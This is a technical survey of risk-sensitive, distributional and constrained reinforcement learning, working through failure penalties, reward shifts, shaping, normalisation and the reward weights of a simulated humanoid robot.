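# Risk-sensitive, distributional and constrained reinforcement learning in practice

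## Rewards, returns and five ways to make bad outcomes count more

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to make high scores more likely. Engineers have used it to train walking robots, driving software, game players and chatbots. The standard version judges behaviour by its average score, which can be good even if the behaviour occasionally leads to disaster. Three overlapping lines of research address this problem. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning gives bad outcomes extra weight, distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole spread of outcomes, and constrained reinforcement learning caps the amount of harm.

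People often give bad outcomes extra weight. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (Prashanth and Fu, 2022) describes a commuter with an important early meeting who takes a road that is slower on average to avoid the occasional enormous delay on the faster one.

### The basic concepts

At each step the learner observes a *state*, such as the joint angles of a robot, and picks an *action*. It then receives a single number called the *reward*, and any negative term in the reward is a *penalty*. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. Many tasks come in *episodes*, such as one game or one drive, that end when the learner reaches a terminal state, while others go on indefinitely.

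The aim is a high *return*, which is the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, usually with a discount on later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it favours policies that reach their goal quickly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away.

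Write $V(s)$ for the average return from state $s$ under the current policy, and $Q(s,a)$ for the average return when the learner takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards. The *advantage* of the action is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The advantage always averages to zero over the policy's choices. So unless all the available actions are equally good, some have a positive advantage and others a negative one, however good or bad the state is overall.

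Policy-gradient methods use the advantage to train the network. The learner runs its policy, records what happened, and shifts the network's parameters so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. Larger advantages produce larger shifts. Each return comes from a single run and depends partly on chance, and Murphy warns that gradient estimates of this kind can have very high variance. The usual way to reduce this variance is to add a *critic*, a second network that predicts the return. The algorithm subtracts this prediction from the observed return to estimate the advantage.

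### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose a learner has two actions and each episode lasts one step. The safe action gives 3 for certain. The risky action gives 10 with probability 0.95, and with probability 0.05 it ends in a failure, for which the designer has set a penalty of 100. The risky action's average return is

$$0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5$$

A *risk-neutral* learner maximizes average return alone, so it takes the risky action every time and fails once in twenty tries.

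If the learner starts by choosing each action half the time, its average return is 3.75. The safe action then has an advantage of −0.75, so training makes it rarer even though its reward is positive. The risky action's advantage of +0.75 is an average over trials that give +6.25 nineteen times in twenty and −103.75 otherwise. The policy therefore drifts towards risk through many small updates, with an occasional large update in the other direction.

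In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) also uses a penalty of 100 when warning that safety is more than negative reward. An agent that incurs this penalty for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. Bista adds that such a penalty can also fail because its scale is badly chosen or because the value estimate extrapolates poorly to unfamiliar situations. In the safe-or-risky example, the learner correctly maximises the average without either of these problems, but the average is the wrong objective, assuming the designer minds failure more than the figure of 100 implies.

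### Why zero is partly a convention

The sign and size of a reward, such as a penalty of 100, mean little in isolation. The table below shows the same problem under four reward scales.

| Change to the rewards | Safe | Risky, success | Risky, failure | Risky, average | Better on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 10 | −100 | 4.5 | Risky |
| Add 100 to every reward | 103 | 110 | 0 | 104.5 | Risky |
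| Divide every reward by 100 | 0.03 | 0.10 | −1 | 0.045 | Risky |
| Double the failure penalty only | 3 | 10 | −200 | −0.5 | Safe |

The second row has no negative rewards, but the problem is the same. When episode length is fixed, adding a constant $c$ to each of $T$ rewards adds $cT$ to every policy's return (or the same discounted total), so the ranking of policies cannot change. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number, which also preserves the ranking. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) gives both rules and stresses that the scaling must apply to *all* the rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise counts positive scaling among the changes that preserve the set of best policies. In tasks that never end, adding $c$ to every reward raises every state's value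 by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the ranking again stays the same. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) contains a short proof that such an offset leaves all advantages unchanged.

Shifting all the values or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the ratios of the differences between them. In the example, failure is 110 below success and the safe action is 7 below success, so the risky action has the higher average whenever the chance of failure is below 7/110, or about 6.4%. Doubling only the penalty lowers that threshold to 7/210, or about 3.3%, so at a failure rate of 5% the safe action now has the higher average. Comparing penalties across two systems requires a ratio like this, because the raw numbers may be on different scales.

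The rules concern which policy is best and don't guarantee that a learning algorithm will reach it by the same route. A common exploration rule chooses actions with probabilities that depend exponentially on their estimated rewards. In Murphy's example, two actions with estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 get probabilities of 45% and 55%. Multiplying both estimates by ten, with the rule's other settings unchanged, changes the probabilities to roughly 12% and 88%. The better action is unchanged, but the learner tries the other one far less often.

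Shifting rewards also stops being harmless when behaviour can end the episode. Suppose a robot needs 20 steps to reach a goal worth 10, with zero reward otherwise and no discounting. It can also step off a ledge at once, ending the episode with a reward of 0, so reaching the goal is better. Subtracting 1 from every reward brings the goal route's total to −10 and the ledge's to −1, so the best policy is to jump. Adding 1 instead, with a time limit of 100 steps, brings the goal route's total to 30, while pacing about until time runs out totals 100. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) make the general point in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that subtracting a large enough constant produces policies that terminate as fast as possible, and adding one produces policies that avoid termination.

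Their repair draws on *reward shaping*, which adds extra reward terms to guide learning. One form of shaping gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The intermediate potentials cancel in the discounted sum over an episode. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that every policy starting from a given state therefore gains or loses the same constant, provided that terminal states have a potential of zero (or at least that the leftover term at the end does not depend on the actions taken). A constant shift in reward is the special case in which all nonterminal states share one potential. Because the terminal potential is zero, a designer who subtracts $b$ from each ordinary reward has to subtract $b/(1-\gamma)$ from the last one. This larger amount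 equals the last step's own subtraction plus the discounted sum of all the subtractions that would have followed if the episode had continued forever, so ending early no longer avoids them. The formula needs $\gamma$ below 1; De Asis and colleagues give a variant for undiscounted episodes.

### Five remedies

The most direct remedy is a larger penalty. Once the failure penalty in the example passes 130, the risky action's average drops below 3 and a risk-neutral learner switches to the safe action.

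Asymmetric shaping subtracts reward for approaching danger without adding the same amount back for retreating. Subtracting 2 whenever the learner picks an action that could fail would lower the risky average to 2.5, and the learner would receive the penalty on every risky trial instead of one in twenty. The asymmetry is essential because a potential-based term cancels out over the episode and cannot change the best policy. However, only potential-based terms rule out gaining extra reward by repeating a loop, so the asymmetry also removes that protection. Murphy mentions a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

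A designer can also leave the reward alone, count failures separately as a cost, and limit the expected cost. The algorithm raises the penalty per failure, called the *Lagrange multiplier*, while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy is below the limit. With a limit of one failure per hundred episodes, the learner in the example could take the risky action one time in five.

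In distributional reinforcement learning, the critic predicts a 95% chance of 10 and a 5% chance of −100 instead of the single figure 4.5. This alone changes no decision, because the agent still chooses the higher average, and 4.5 is more than 3. Its decisions can change only if the designer adds a rule that uses the extra information.

A *risk measure* provides such a rule by turning a distribution of returns into one number. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. With $\alpha = 0.1$, half of the risky action's worst tenth of outcomes are failures and half are successes, so its CVaR is −45, compared with 3 for the safe action.

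These methods can be combined. For instance, *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constrains the CVaR of the cost, so the limit applies to the worst episodes rather than the average one. Prashanth and Fu organise their survey around whether risk goes in the objective or in a constraint, and do not recommend one over the other.

### What a designer has to know

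A penalty suits harms whose cost can be measured in the same units as the reward. If a failure means a broken part and an hour of lost production, the designer can work out that cost and let the learner maximise the average. If a failure in the example really does cost 100, the learner is right to take the risky action.

Many harms have no agreed numerical value, so the size of the penalty is guesswork. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that fixed penalties fit soft preferences but are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. A penalty coefficient sets how much one quantity counts against another, possibly in different units, but it doesn't show how much harm the trained system will do. In one of the paper's examples, finding a workable coefficient for a network that had to reach 50% sparsity took seven full training runs. The paper also raises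 an accountability problem, because lowering a coefficient relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning. Its evidence comes from deep learning in general, but *CSPO* (2026) reports a related difficulty in reinforcement learning, where penalty methods often need large, problem-specific coefficients that can make gradients noisier and behaviour too cautious.

A limit suits a designer who knows how many failures are tolerable but cannot put a number on how bad each one is. A fixed penalty works poorly in this case, as the safe-or-risky example shows. With a penalty below 130, the best policy always takes the risk and fails 5% of the time, while with a penalty above 130 it never takes the risk. At exactly 130 every mixture of the two actions ties, so no fixed penalty singles out a policy with a failure rate of 1%. Ramirez and colleagues prove a similar result for a small non-convex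 problem, where every coefficient below 1 gives a solution that ignores the constraint and every coefficient above 1 gives one that over-satisfies it. They concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a limit satisfied in training may not hold on new data.

A limit on *expected* cost permits some failures by design, so it is not enough when the tolerable failure rate is zero. Bista cautions that a policy may break even that limit while the multiplier is still adjusting. For collisions and similar physical hazards, Bista recommends adding a filter that blocks or corrects unsafe actions before the system executes them.

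The last check is how often failures occur in training. In the example, a batch of 20 risky trials contains no failure about 36% of the time. If the failure rate were one in 10,000, a batch of 1,000 trials would contain none about 90% of the time, and in those batches the failure penalty would have no direct effect, whatever its size. Few samples inform an estimate of CVaR either, because it depends only on the tail of the distribution. Prashanth and Fu considered special sampling techniques necessary for estimating it, and in 2022 they knew of no reinforcement-learning algorithm that used such a technique and provably converged.

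Engineering effort also affects the choice of method. *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) acknowledges that CVaR is effective for rare but critical events, but uses a cost limit because it is close to a widely used algorithm, whereas CVaR would have required a distributional critic and tuning risk parameters. However, a cost limit does not make rare failures easier to sample. When real failures almost never occur in training, the designer has to score something more frequent, such as near misses, either through shaping or through the cost that the limit applies to.

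## Choosing the size and timing of a failure penalty

Before training starts, a designer can check most of a failure penalty's effects with a few short calculations. The first is the break-even size. The rest adjust for episode endings, shaping terms and normalisation, which each change how much of that size reaches the learner.

### The break-even penalty

In the safe-or-risky example, the break-even penalty is 130, where the risky action's average of $9.5 - 0.05P$ equals the safe action's 3. For any gamble of this kind, let $R$ be the reward for success, $S$ the reward for playing safe and $p$ the probability of failure. The break-even penalty is

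$$P^* = \frac{R - S}{p} - R$$

Because $p$ is in the denominator, the penalty has to grow roughly tenfold each time failures become ten times rarer.

| Failure probability | Break-even penalty | Standard deviation of the risky return at that penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 130 | 31 |
| 1% | 690 | 70 |
| 0.1% | 6,990 | 221 |
| 0.01% | 69,990 | 700 |

As the last column shows, larger penalties increase the number of trials needed to estimate the risky action's average. Reaching a standard error of 1 takes about 930 trials in the first row and about 490,000 in the last.

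Solving the same equation for $p$ gives $(R-S)/(R+P)$, the highest failure probability at which the gamble is still worth taking. A penalty of 690 means accepting a 1% chance of failure in exchange for a gain of 7, which is easier to defend in a design review than the number 690 alone. No finite penalty rules out every gamble, because the gamble is worth taking whenever the failure probability is small enough.

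*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in theory, any penalty above some finite threshold is enough to prevent failure. The proof covers deterministic systems that start in a state from which failure is avoidable, so the agent never has the option of accepting a small probability of failure in exchange for more reward. It also assumes that once failure has become unavoidable, it happens within a fixed time.

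That fixed time matters because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. If the penalty comes $T$ steps after the mistake, its weight in the return is $\gamma^T$, so the designer has to divide the break-even figure by $\gamma^T$. For a delay of 100 steps, dividing by $\gamma^T$ multiplies the penalty by 2.7 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and by about 38,000 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earliest event that makes failure certain. For a robot driving along a shelf, that event is crossing the edge, which happens before the robot hits the floor.

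The minimum penalty also depends on the ordinary rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with $\gamma = 0.6$. When the only reward was 1 for sitting at the target position, any penalty above zero was enough. When the satellite received 1 for being near the target altitude at any speed, the minimum rose to 111, because it could now collect rewards in states from which it could no longer be saved. Deducting reward for high speed and thrust instead raised the minimum to 136, because the deductions made some safe states look worse than states where failure was unavoidable.

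Two papers give formulas for designers who know little about the task except its range of rewards. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, consider deterministic tasks in which an unsafe action leads to a violation within $H$ steps. If the learner pays $C$ on every step after the violation, safe actions are best whenever

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

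With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, that is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6. The paper also sketches a version for random dynamics, in which the required penalty grows without limit as the unsafe action's risk approaches the safe action's.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) accounts for randomness directly. It sets the penalty to the range of rewards multiplied by $D/C$, where $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode and $C$ measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of ending safely. In the safe-or-risky example, the range is 7, $D$ is 1 and $C$ is 0.05, which gives a penalty of 140. The paper presents this value as the exact threshold, but the true break-even in this example is 130, so the formula is better treated as a cautious bound.

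Since $D$ and $C$ are usually unknown, their algorithm uses the gap between the lowest and highest values the critic has predicted so far. In a simulated navigation task where any collision ended the episode, it failed far less often than two constrained algorithms with a cost limit of zero, though it earned lower returns. This shortcut sets $C$ to 1 and relies on repeated failures to raise the penalty in noisier tasks, so it is a poor fit for failures that almost never occur in training.

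### What ending the episode already costs

When a learner fails, it often loses more than the explicit penalty. Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, and a fall ends the episode. The robot then loses up to $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ in future rewards. If it loses the full 100, an explicit penalty of 5 increases the loss by only 5%, so removing the penalty would probably change very little.

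Reward scaling can obscure how a failure penalty compares with the reward lost by falling. LeggedGym-Ex, a framework for training legged robots in simulation, multiplies every reward weight by the length of a control step, which is 0.02 seconds by default, according to its guide *Developing Custom Reward Functions*. A velocity-tracking weight of 1 therefore yields at most 0.02 per step, and a fall forfeits up to 2 in future reward. A termination weight of −10, the largest the guide lists as typical, becomes a penalty of −0.2, a tenth of that maximum loss.

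Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) isolated this effect in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. They fine-tuned a policy for landing a simulated spacecraft while a supervisor could trigger an emergency stop. With the reward for a stop set to zero, the training method should have left the original policy unchanged. But the algorithm treated each stop as the end of the episode, so the policy learned to avoid stops anyway and its landing success rate collapsed.

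Pronovost and colleagues fixed this by changing what the critic learns from a stop. When an algorithm marks a transition as a *termination*, the critic's training target contains only the final reward. When it marks the transition as a *truncation*, the target also includes $\gamma V(s')$, the discounted predicted value of continuing from the next state. Their method used truncation with a reward of −1 per stop, so the penalty for stopping was exactly the amount they had chosen. The same distinction applies to time limits. A robot that is still upright when it reaches the time limit hasn't failed, so the critic shouldn't learn that its future value is zero.

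Before adding a penalty, the designer should therefore work out how much return a competent policy loses by failing, and count that loss towards the break-even figure. To keep their experiments clean, Thomas and colleagues instead removed the constant "alive bonus" from several standard robot tasks, because it already encoded the safety objective.

### When failing early pays

As with the robot on the ledge, negative ordinary rewards can make it worthwhile to end the episode, even when failure carries a penalty. Suppose each step costs 0.1, 100 steps remain, and a crash carries a penalty of 5. Carrying on costs 10 without discounting, or 6.3 with $\gamma = 0.99$, so crashing immediately is the better choice either way. To prevent this, the penalty has to exceed

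$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

where $c$ is the cost per step and $n$ the number of steps left. A reward for reaching the goal relaxes the condition. With a bonus of 10 at step 100, the discounted total for carrying on rises to about −2.7, and crashing no longer pays. But a learner that has never reached the goal has no evidence of that bonus, so it can still settle on crashing early in training.

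Something like this may have happened in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026), where a simulated robot arm had to reach past two pillars. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and a policy trained without a proximity penalty collapsed to colliding 100% of the time. Hao doesn't give a cause. In the final reward, though, each step carried a penalty of 0.05 plus the distance to the goal in metres, while a collision carried a penalty of 0.2. If the preliminary runs used similar numbers, the penalty for colliding was smaller than the total penalty for four more steps. Hao solved the problem by letting the episode continue after a collision.

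*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a general rule for undiscounted tasks. If the loop of states with the highest total reward has a positive total, the best policy never ends the episode, and if the total is negative, the best policy always ends it. *DERAIL* (2020) has two small test environments that show whether an implementation is biased toward ending or prolonging episodes. In both, the learner can move between two states until time runs out or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that ends episodes early does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version.

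highway-env's *Rewards* page, which documents a set of simulated driving tasks, deals with the problem by forbidding negative rewards in most of them. The reward combines a speed term with weight $a$ and a collision term with weight $b$, and by convention the designers rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. They explain that negative rewards may encourage the car to crash early rather than risk a worse total. With $a = b = 1$, a slow safe step earns 0.5, a fast safe step earns 1, and a crash at top speed earns 0.5 on its final step. The crash step itself is hardly a punishment. The deterrent is the loss of everything afterwards, worth between 50 and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

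The page also justifies the rescaling by saying that shifting rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. That isn't true when a crash can end the episode, so the direction of the shift matters. Positive rewards suit driving along a road, where there is nothing to finish. In a task that can be completed, the learner may avoid finishing so that it can keep collecting rewards, as *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out. highway-env makes an exception for its parking task, where the reward is minus the distance to the target position. If a collision ends the episode there, the collision weight has to exceed the total penalty for the remaining driving.

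LeggedGym-Ex, derived from the widely used legged_gym, offers a different fix. It sums the reward terms at each step and replaces a negative total with zero. Its *legged_robot_config.py* reference lists this option as on by default. The option helps most at the start of training, when the robot receives almost no reward for tracking its commands and many small penalties for jerky movement. Without it, falling over would be the quickest way for the robot to avoid further penalties.

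The floor also hides information from the learner. Suppose a step earns 1.0 for tracking and loses 0.3 to small penalties, for a total of 0.7. A collision penalty of 2 should bring this down to −1.3, but the floor stops it at 0, so the collision lowers the reward by only 0.7. If the total was already below zero, the collision doesn't change that step's reward. Once the reward is at the floor, the learner can't distinguish a light knock from a violent one, or a penalty of 2 from one of 200. If the robot earns zero for long enough, falling no longer lowers its return either.

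In the code that LeggedGym-Ex documents, the training logs total each reward term before clipping, so a graph can show a substantial collision penalty that the learner never received. The same code leaves the termination term out of the clipped sum, so the floor doesn't apply to it. But the published listing doesn't add the term back, so anyone who sets the termination weight should check that it reaches the learner.

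### A terminal penalty or a graded warning

A single penalty at the moment of failure is simple, and it leaves the learner free to choose any route that avoids failure. But it gives no information until the learner fails. The alternative is a graded signal that changes as the learner approaches danger.

Hao compared penalizing an arm only for collisions with also penalizing it for getting close to obstacles. The arm couldn't sense the pillars, so it could learn about them only through rewards. Hao trained it with pillars of 30 mm radius and then tested it with wider ones. One group of policies was trained with only a collision penalty, set to 0.2 (the standard value), 5 or 10. Another group was trained with the standard collision penalty plus a proximity penalty, which began 8 cm from each pillar and rose with the square of how far the arm intruded into that zone, up to 1.5 per step.

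| Reward | Clearance at the training radius | Safe arrivals, 30 mm pillars | Safe arrivals, 55 mm pillars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Penalty 0.2 plus graded charge | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

A collision penalty is zero everywhere outside the pillar. Since each step is also penalized, the best policy passes as close to the surface as it can, and a larger collision penalty only discourages touching it. The graded penalty rewards extra clearance before contact. It also sped up training. The median run stopped colliding within 15,000 steps, compared with about 127,500 without it. But it made paths about 19% longer and caused a few more failures to reach distant targets. The study tested only two enlarged collision penalties on one simulated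 task, so a still larger one might have done better.

Hao's penalty is meant to change which policy is best. A designer who wants faster learning without changing the best policy can use potential-based shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged for any potential $\Phi$. If the terminal potential is zero, the discounted shaping terms sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state $s_0$. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other kind of shaping term is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

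This guarantee means that the terminal penalty still has to pass the break-even test without help from shaping. Suppose the edge of a ledge has a potential of −2 and safe ground has a potential of 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, stepping to the edge gives a shaping reward of −1.98 and stepping back gives +2, which sum to zero after discounting. Falling off also gives +2, because the terminal potential is zero, so failure cancels the earlier penalty for approaching the edge.

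Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial value estimates already include the potential. The shaping therefore acts like a choice of initial estimates, which enough experience will override.

With asymmetric shaping, a recovery no longer cancels the full penalty for a setback. Suppose the designer sets the penalty for a setback at $k > 1$ times the loss in potential, but the reward for a recovery at only the loss itself. Ignoring discounting, each round trip of size $\delta$ then carries a net penalty of $(k-1)\delta$. With $k = 2$ and $\delta = 2$, going to the edge and back carries a net penalty of 2, whether or not the learner ever falls.

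The penalty applies to every setback, including useful ones. A robot that has to back away from its goal to get around an obstacle is penalised for the detour. A robot that wobbles in place is penalised for each wobble, so noisy sensors or a faster control loop can increase the total penalty without increasing the danger. If the reward favours progress instead, the robot may be able to gain reward by moving back and forth. Hao's reward function rewarded every metre of progress towards the goal and added no extra penalty for retreating, so the arm could in principle have exploited this loop. In practice, one forward step could earn at most 0.05, while the two steps of the loop incurred a penalty of at least 0.10. Designers can run this check on any asymmetric term in a minute or two.

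Evidence from robots suggests that potential-based terms are useful mainly because they are forgiving. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run with three sets of rewards, with ten training runs for each set. The first set contained only basic rewards, the second added direct rewards for upright posture, body height and leg symmetry, and the third turned those three terms into potentials.

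All three sets reached similar performance, and the potentials sped up learning only slightly. The variance in final reward between runs was 0.95 with potentials, 1.9 with direct rewards and 2.0 with neither. The researchers also varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Potentials gave much more consistent results across that range, while heavily weighted direct rewards made the robot sacrifice running for posture. The robot's body height was 0.596 m with the direct height reward and 0.639 m with the potential version, against a target of 0.60 m.

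To get stable training, Jeon and colleagues had to set $\gamma$ to 1 in the shaping formula while keeping it at 0.99 elsewhere, and they acknowledge that this gives up the strict guarantee. The usual formula slightly penalizes a robot for holding still in a good state. With a potential of 5 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot receives a shaping reward of $0.99 \times 5 - 5 = -0.05$ on every step.

If any route that avoids failure is acceptable, a terminal penalty is enough, with potential-based terms to speed up learning. If the system needs a safety margin because obstacles may be larger than in training or sensors may be wrong, the designer should penalise proximity to obstacles directly and accept some loss of performance.

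### What the optimiser receives

Many training programs rescale rewards before the algorithm uses them. A common method divides each reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of returns, then clips anything beyond a limit such as 10. The division does not change the ranking of policies, but it does change how strongly each reward affects learning.

Take the risky action with its 5% failure rate and suppose the learner always chooses it. After division by the standard deviation, the rewards look like this:

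| Penalty set by the designer | Failure | Success | Safe action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 130 | −4.26 | 0.33 | 0.098 |
| 1,000 | −4.54 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | −4.58 | 0.0046 | 0.0014 |

Raising the penalty from 130 to 10,000 barely changes the signal for failure, because the penalty is divided by a standard deviation that it largely determines. The increase mainly shrinks every other reward by a factor of about 70, so raising the penalty further mostly weakens the signal for the task itself.

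Clipping causes a worse problem when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.01%, the break-even penalty is 69,990 and the standard deviation is 700, so a failure becomes −100 after dividing by the standard deviation. Clipping at a limit of 10 changes this to −10, which corresponds to a penalty of 7,000 in the original units. This is about a tenth of the break-even penalty, so the risky action is again better on average.

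If the running estimate gives more weight to recent data, it also falls as the policy becomes safer, so the next failure gets a larger scaled penalty than earlier ones. Some normalisers subtract the average reward, which changes the incentive to end the episode, as described above. Implementations of PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm that changes the policy in small, clipped steps) also often standardise the advantages within each batch. The advantage of a single failure in a batch of 1,000 can then be at most about 32 standard deviations below the batch mean, however large the penalty.

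Cost limits have a similar problem. *SafeExplorer* (2026) normalised rewards but not costs in its two constrained baselines. The Lagrange multiplier therefore weighs raw costs against rescaled rewards, so the effect of a given multiplier changes with the scale of the rewards.

Some algorithms also give the policy a bonus for acting randomly, which encourages exploration. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that a large enough bonus outweighs any fixed penalty, so the penalty has to rise with the weight of the bonus.

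The *effective penalty* is useful to log. It is the ratio of the penalty to the other rewards at stake, both measured after all clipping, scaling and normalisation. If it is below the break-even ratio, the penalty is too small, whatever its value in the code.

### Signs of an excessive penalty, and how to raise one gradually

The most visible sign of an excessive penalty is a robot that stands still. Early in training, most movements lead to failure, so doing nothing has the best average return, and a learner that does nothing never discovers that skilled movement is safe. *RLVP* (2026) calls this the "inaction trap". In its experiments, training on a penalty with no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero on every run. In the experiments of Pronovost and colleagues, policies trained only to avoid interventions kept the spacecraft away from the ground instead of landing it. All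 of these policies would look excellent if judged by failure rate alone, so the failure rate is useful only alongside the task success rate.

Another sign that the penalty is too large is a critic whose errors jump from batch to batch. Critics usually train on squared error, so failing to predict a penalty of 1,000 adds a million to the loss, while an ordinary error of 1 adds 1. Batches that contain a failure pull the predictions sharply down, and the other batches pull them back up. *Viability of Future Actions* and *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) warn that very large penalties can cause numerical instability. Even when learning stays stable, it slows down. Thomas and colleagues found that larger penalties led to fewer violations but slower gains in reward.

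The usual remedy is a curriculum, which starts with a small penalty and raises it as the learner improves. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* notes that earlier researchers used curricula against this instability. ROSARL's estimate similarly starts at zero and grows with the range of values the critic has predicted. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a simpler two-stage version for its penalty baselines on a quadrotor, with penalties of 1 and 1,000. Training began from a policy that could already fly the course without any penalty, which avoided poor early exploration.

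A sensible schedule keeps the penalty at or near zero until the learner can complete the task, then raises it in stages, with success and failure rates checked before each increase. The final penalty has to reach the break-even figure because it determines which policy is best. Each increase makes the critic's predictions out of date, so it helps to train the critic alone for a while before updating the policy again. Pronovost and colleagues did this at the start of fine-tuning, freezing the policy for the first 200,000 of 2.5 million steps. If the algorithm reuses old experience, its stored rewards also need to be recalculated with the new penalty, or it will learn from several penalties at once.

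A curriculum lets the learner fail often and with little penalty early in training. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on real hardware the designer needs either a policy that already performs reasonably well or a separate system that blocks dangerous actions.

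## Penalties in published robot and game systems

Most walking robots learn in a simulator, where thousands of copies can fall without damage. Their designers usually publish the reward as a table of terms and weights, and the weights are easy to misread. For example, NVIDIA's simulation framework Isaac Lab includes a training recipe for the Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 motorised joints. The recipe gives a fall a weight of −200 and perfect tracking of the commanded speed a weight of 1.

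### What a fall costs the H1

These are the main terms of the H1 reward, from the copy of the official code in Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정*:

| Term | Weight | How it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall | −200 | Once, on the step that ends the episode |
| Following the commanded velocity | 1 | Every step, from 0 to 1 |
| Following the commanded turning rate | 1 | Every step, from 0 to 1 |
| Standing on one foot while stepping | 0.25 | Every step, up to 0.4 seconds |
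| Sliding feet | −0.25 | Per metre per second of sliding |
| Ankles past their soft limits | −1 | Per radian |
| Hips and arms away from the default pose | −0.2 each | Per radian |
| Torso away from the default pose | −0.1 | Per radian |

The fall term does not apply when an episode simply runs out of time, as Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* confirms.

Like LeggedGym-Ex, Isaac Lab multiplies every weight by the length of a time step. In the base settings for these walking tasks, given in Isaac Lab's *Hydra Configuration System*, the physics runs in 0.005-second increments and the policy acts on every fourth one. A step therefore lasts 0.02 seconds, and a 20-second episode has 1,000 steps. At that step length, a fall subtracts 4 from the reward and a step of perfect velocity tracking adds 0.02.

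The penalty for a fall therefore cancels the velocity-tracking reward from 200 steps, or four seconds of walking. A robot that walks well also collects the turning reward, which doubles its total to 0.04 per step, so the penalty cancels only two seconds of the combined reward. Perfect tracking over a full episode yields a reward of 40, ten times the penalty.

The fall also ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, tracking perfectly forever earns a discounted return of $0.04/(1-0.99) = 4$. A robot that falls can therefore lose 4 in future reward in addition to the penalty of 4, so the weight of −200 roughly doubles the loss from ending the episode.

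Multiplying rewards by the step length makes the penalty for a one-off event depend on the control frequency. The *Rewards* page for mjlab, another robot-learning framework, explains that this scaling keeps episode totals the same whether a task runs at 50 or 200 steps per second. That works for rewards the robot earns on every step, but a fall happens once, so its penalty shrinks with the step length. At 200 steps per second, the H1's penalty for falling would be 1 instead of 4, while a second of good walking would earn the same reward as before. Keeping the fall penalty constant when the control frequency changes requires rescaling its weight.

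### A training log with the same numbers

Arm's *Train a Humanoid Locomotion Policy with Isaac Lab on DGX Spark* includes a log that readers can use to check this arithmetic. It comes from the 15th round of H1 training, when every episode ended in a fall after an average of 61 steps, or 1.2 seconds. The fall term in the log is −0.2, which is the penalty of 4 divided by the 20 seconds of a full episode. The sum of all the listed terms, multiplied by 20, is −5.33, close to the logged average episode reward of −5.35.

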